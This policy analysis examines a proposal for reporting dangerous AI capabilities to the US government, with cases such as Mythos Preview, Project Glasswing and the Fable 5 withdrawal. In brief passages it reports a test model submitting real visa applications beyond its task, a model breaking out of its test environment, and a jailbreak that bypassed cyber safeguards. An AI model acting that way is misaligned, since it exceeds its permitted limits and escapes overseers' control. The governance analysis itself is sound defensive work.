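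The June 2026 executive order, which invites companies to give the government 30 days with a new model, could help official testers find a dangerous capability before release. The White House has announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models' capabilities but is not publishing it, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). So outsiders can't check whether testers must pass a serious finding to the agencies that would respond.

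#### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, so it found the real one on a government website. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force responded by telling developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to move quickly to remedy any harm.

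The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so this demand does not by itself create a legal duty. But its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI.

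At the same meeting, the Force chose Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who oversees research and engineering, to design a reporting process for AI companies. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. "Other issues" might cover a dangerous capability that nobody has yet misused, but the named examples are all things that have already gone wrong. The Force also commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risks. It will cover biosecurity and dual-use applications, so capability reporting could still come up there.

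#### Federal guidance on incidents

The day after the meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents. It covers every stage of an incident, from preparation to public disclosure. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent breaches its operator's limits through significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. A near-miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer reports that the guidance creates channels for sharing information about both with the three agencies.

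The word "uninstructed" excludes most capability findings, because people testing for dangerous capabilities usually tell the model to attempt the dangerous task. If the model designs a pathogen as requested and stays within its limits, there is no control incident, however alarming the result. The guidance would cover a model that broke out of its test environment, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face breach, but not an earlier test showing that the same model could find and exploit unknown flaws when told to.

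The guidance does make some progress towards the common language of the fourth recommendation. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set clear criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, but list these scores among the areas for future work. Until a shared scale exists, two companies could still grade the same event differently. NIST had also brought together more than 400 people in May 2026 to discuss incident management. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information-sharing and clearer responsibilities among the remaining tasks.

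Getting candid reports is a problem for any of these channels. Hoefer points out that a good incident report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. The legal protection that the IAPS authors wanted for capability reports would therefore matter here too.

### Who has used the proposal

The proposal's documented influence is modest. The clearest case is its citation in Pistillo and Stix's 2024 paper on precursory capabilities. There is no documented link between the proposal and the Super Intelligence Force, Michael's reporting process or the October guidance.

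A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that NIST, NSA and CISA explicitly base their practices on established cybersecurity guidance, and IAPS borrowed from cybersecurity too. Shayne Longpre and colleagues did the same in 2025, when they proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center for flaws in general-purpose AI systems. Their centre would send reports of a flaw to the companies and other parties affected, which is closer to what CERT/CC did with the Wi-Fi flaw.

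## Acting on a report: who responds, and how much time they have

Under the proposal's second recommendation, the president or Congress would set up a working group of defenders for each type of risk and put an agency in charge of it. The authors tentatively suggest these leads:

| Type of risk | Lead |
|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security |
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services |
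| Nuclear and radiological weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Cyberattacks | CISA |
| Deception, persuasion and manipulation | CISA |
| Model autonomy | A team inside the coordinator |

Each group would also include other agencies, companies and civil society organisations. Its members would check the reported capability, plan a response and watch for further gains. The coordinator could send a report to all members at once, and each agency would already know whom to work with. If a capability could kill hundreds of people or more, the president and the National Security Council would take over coordination.

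The coordinator would handle reports about model autonomy itself, because no agency is suited to them. The Hugging Face breach partly involved model autonomy, so the coordinator, an office of 15 people whose main job is sorting reports, would have had to lead that part of the response.

CISA would lead two of the six groups, but it has shrunk since 2024. By April 2026 it had lost more than a third of its workforce, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and President Trump had proposed cutting its next budget by as much as $707 million.

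### What defenders could do

The proposal lists possible responses for each kind of defender:

- Governments could test similar models to see how widespread the capability is, strengthen infrastructure against it, warn allies or tighten export controls.
- Developers could limit who uses the model, how often and for what. They could also pause its development, withdraw it, or guard its weights more closely.
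- Companies that rent out computing power could keep records of their customers, refuse to host a dangerous model, or shut it down.

The sixth recommendation is that developers decide much of this in advance. For each dangerous capability, a response plan would set out what the developer would do and which outside defenders it would involve. The developer would also meet those defenders regularly and rehearse crises with them. US law already requires nuclear plants and some chemical facilities to submit emergency or security plans to the government. The authors think a similar rule could work for AI, but they were unsure which agency would receive the plans and penalise developers that didn't comply.

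The seventh recommendation covers capabilities that help defenders. Working groups would tell developers which of these capabilities they need, and developers would test for them and share the findings through the coordinator. These findings would need much the same protection as findings about dangerous capabilities, because a model that finds security holes for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

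### When defenders have time to act

According to the proposal, a response can succeed only if adversaries either don't yet know that the capability exists or know about it but can't get a model that has it. A leak or a social media post can reveal the capability. Adversaries can get a model that has it if someone steals one, a developer openly releases the weights, or another developer catches up. When the risk is loss of control, the developer must also have the model itself secured, because secrecy doesn't help if the model is the threat.

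The first condition is hard to maintain. In spring 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked the existence of Claude Mythos Preview, its model with advanced hacking abilities, two weeks before announcing it. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that the leaked post warned of models that could outpace defenders. From then on, how much time defenders had depended on keeping comparable models away from attackers.

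### The cyber scenario and Claude Mythos Preview

In the proposal's cyber scenario, a developer reports that its model can attack critical infrastructure, and the coordinator alerts CISA. CISA checks the result and informs the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws in several infrastructure sectors so that operators can patch them. A year later an adversary has a similar model, but its attacks have little effect.

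Mythos Preview was a real case with many of the same stages. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access for defensive work instead of releasing the model to the public.

| Stage | In the scenario | With Mythos Preview | Official channel in spring 2026 |
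|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The developer's tests during training | Anthropic's own use of the unreleased model | Not needed |
| Report | To the coordinator, which alerts CISA | Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed senior officials before the launch, including at CISA and CAISI | None made public for capability reports |
| Verification | CISA checks the result | Axios reported that CAISI was testing the model, but CISA still had no access two weeks after the launch | Voluntary testing by CAISI |
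| Escalation | CISA informs the National Security Council | Cabinet members contacted AI companies and banks | No set procedure made public |
| Early access | Agencies work with the developer | Anthropic started the programme and later sought approval for some additions | None |
| Patching | Several infrastructure sectors | Partners' own products and open-source software | CVD, for each individual flaw |

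The warnings spread largely through calls and meetings between senior officials and executives. A week before the launch, Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, about the security of their models, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). In April, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell urgently summoned the heads of the largest banks to warn them. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* quoted White House adviser Kevin Hassett as saying that Anthropic had agreed to delay a public release until officials had "figured everything out". No comparable meeting with water utilities or hospitals is publicly known.

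Project Glasswing began with Anthropic and 11 other organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

The government's role in choosing participants caused conflict. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the administration approved a further list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Clear rules on who could approve participants might have prevented the dispute.

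By the launch, software maintainers had patched the flaws in the three cases Anthropic described in detail. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in FFmpeg, a video tool, and the third was a set of Linux kernel flaws that together gave an attacker full control of a machine. But more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, Anthropic said in a technical post. The company could report each of them through ordinary vulnerability disclosure, but no equivalent process existed for reporting the capability that had found them.

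### How long the lead lasts

Defenders in the scenario have a year, but recent measurements suggest they would have less time. The best evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which nobody can withdraw once people have copies.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In one comparison reported by The Decoder, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on a set of 70 cyber tasks. The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones in general abilities by an average of four months since January 2026.

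If a lag of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have caught up between early August and early November 2026. The actual gap could be longer, because Anthropic described the model as a leap rather than a normal step. A government that stole the weights, or already secretly had a similar model, would not have to wait.

Even six months is short for patching. Manufacturers had three months to fix the single Wi-Fi flaw that Vanhoef found, and Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) explain in *Beyond Glasswing* that developers must test each fix to make sure it doesn't break anything, and that the people running the software must then test it again. They judge that AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. Six months may be enough for a browser that updates itself, but a water utility with old equipment and few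 security staff could easily need longer.

Starting six weeks earlier would add almost a quarter to a six-month lead, and Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for at least that long before the announcement. Many Glasswing partners had some of this extra time because they had been using the model for several weeks by the launch. Under CDDC, agencies responsible for power and water could also have started preparing before the announcement.

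### Capabilities that no patch removes

In the proposal's pathogen scenario, researchers find that a biological design tool can design dangerous viruses, including ones that current DNA screening might miss. A government laboratory confirms the result. DNA companies then work with agencies on screening that doesn't rely only on similarity to known pathogens, and the developer limits who can use the tool. Health agencies can also use it to design vaccines.

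These measures make misuse harder, but they don't remove the capability. In the scenario, forecasts suggest that many more people could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months, and some of them might release it openly.

The main weakness in the comparison with software flaws is that a developer cannot fix a capability that will reappear in its competitors' models, whereas the maker of a Wi-Fi router can fix the router. Platformer pointed out that Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from general improvements that every major AI company was pursuing, not from special training. By the time Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* advised the White House that spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly had similar abilities. Anthropic could withhold its own model from the public but could not control what OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

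The Institute argues that early reports give defenders time to strengthen whatever an attacker would target. This works best against cyberattacks, because a model that is good at hacking finds flaws in systems whose owners can fix them. It's less clear how long the benefit would last. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that there might be a huge but finite number of flaws to fix. He also thought each new model might find kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined, in which case defenders would need a new head start every time.

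Defences against biological threats are weaker. Better screening of DNA orders only helps if an attacker can't buy from a company that doesn't use it, and a vaccine made in advance may not match the virus. Manipulation is harder still to defend against, since there is no obvious way to prepare a whole population for it in six months. The authors accept that some defences may be insufficient or impossible, and that governments might then have to limit the development or spread of the capability itself. Officials could learn of such a case through CDDC, but it would not give them the power to act.

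The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep powerful models from bad actors may take money and attention away from upgrading infrastructure. This is a strong objection to relying on restricted access alone, but a weaker one to CDDC, which aims to give defenders time for those upgrades.

### When a government wants to use the capability

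A report that helps one part of the government patch flaws could help another part exploit them. A person familiar with the thinking of several US intelligence agencies told Defense One (2026) that the agencies wanted secure code but also wanted to use AI to find network vulnerabilities. The NSA, which protects government systems and spies on foreign ones, was using Mythos Preview by April, but Axios could not establish how the agency was using it. Other organisations with access were mostly looking for flaws in their own systems.

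Companies may report less if they expect intelligence agencies to exploit their findings. An agency that is using a flaw might also want it to stay unpatched. Aspen Digital notes that, for software flaws, the US government already has a process for weighing such interests against the public's.

The IAPS proposal suggests that the government credibly signal to other countries that it won't use a capability against them. Its voluntary sharing agreements could also limit how agencies use a report. But neither measure settles who decides when CISA wants to patch a flaw and the NSA wants to keep it open. It would be sensible to add a version of the existing process for software flaws, extended to AI capabilities.

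### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class technology with safeguards against cyber misuse. Amazon's researchers soon found a way around those safeguards (a jailbreak) that gave users information they could apply in a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, as CDDC would require, but there was no coordinator to tell at the same time.

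The government learned of the jailbreak almost by accident. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, which he did that day. The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw its models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

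The department then barred Anthropic from providing Fable 5 or the more capable Mythos 5 to foreign nationals, including its own employees, without a licence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access returned the next day.

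The government acted quickly, within about a day of Jassy's call, but its response was weak in checking the finding and choosing a remedy. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that users could get the same results from other available models. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that it remains unclear whether any third party confirmed Amazon's claims. Under CDDC, a working group would have compared Fable 5 with those other models. If the jailbreak added little, officials could have asked Anthropic to block certain uses or limit some accounts while it worked on a fix.

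Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of AI models and has the legal power to order proportionate emergency measures. He considers the legal basis for the June order weak, because a foreign user who sends a prompt to a model on an American server doesn't take the software out of the country. While the controls were in place, Anthropic and the government were reportedly working on shared criteria for deciding when a jailbreak is dangerous. These criteria would do part of what the proposal's triage standard was meant to do, though there is no documented link between the criteria and the proposal.

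### What the authors and their institute advise now

IAPS addressed early access in *Asymmetry by Design*, published in May 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. The paper sets out "differential access", a strategy for giving defenders more use of AI's cyber abilities than attackers get. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, vet users for riskier ones, and restrict the most dangerous to a few trusted defenders.

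Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, two of the CDDC proposal's six authors, also worked on this report. One of its ideas was a small coalition of organisations whose software many others depend on, such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. All three became Glasswing partners. Ee and Kraprayoon point out the resemblance in *Beyond Glasswing* but don't say that Anthropic took the idea from them, and there is no documented evidence that it did.

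They now argue that early access alone will waste the head start. Glasswing's launch partners already have strong security teams, whereas many hospitals, ports and water utilities would struggle to use such a model even if they had it. Ee and Kraprayoon want the government to do three things:

- decide which defenders need help first, starting with services such as power, water, transport and communications;
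- pay for tools that these organisations can use, and test them on digital copies of real control systems;
- send engineers to install the tools where local staff can't.

Acting on reports would cost far more than passing them on. The proposal cites a federal programme that is spending more than $40 million to build automated patching tools for hospitals, at least five times the coordinator's proposed annual budget.

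Aspen Digital published a related proposal by four Comcast employees, who want public rules on who gets early access, in what order and with what duties. Comcast runs communications networks and could benefit from such access, but its employees are right that no AI company can see every gap in the country's infrastructure. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this work. In October 2026, Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access. Security professionals can apply, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

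*After Mythos*, by Rosen and Covino, gives the institute's policy advice, though neither of them co-wrote the 2024 proposal. They want CAISI to receive at least $84 million a year and to negotiate agreements to test companies' internal models. They also propose warning signs that would trigger responses agreed in advance, and an emergency council that could quickly call in outside experts.

Their memo returns to the idea of a central office for information about AI risks, but gives the role to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, working with CAISI. It chooses that office because it can combine companies' reports with classified intelligence, which could give CISA and other defenders better warnings. The arrangement would also bring the reports closer to the agencies with the most to gain from exploiting them, and the memo proposes no safeguard against such use.
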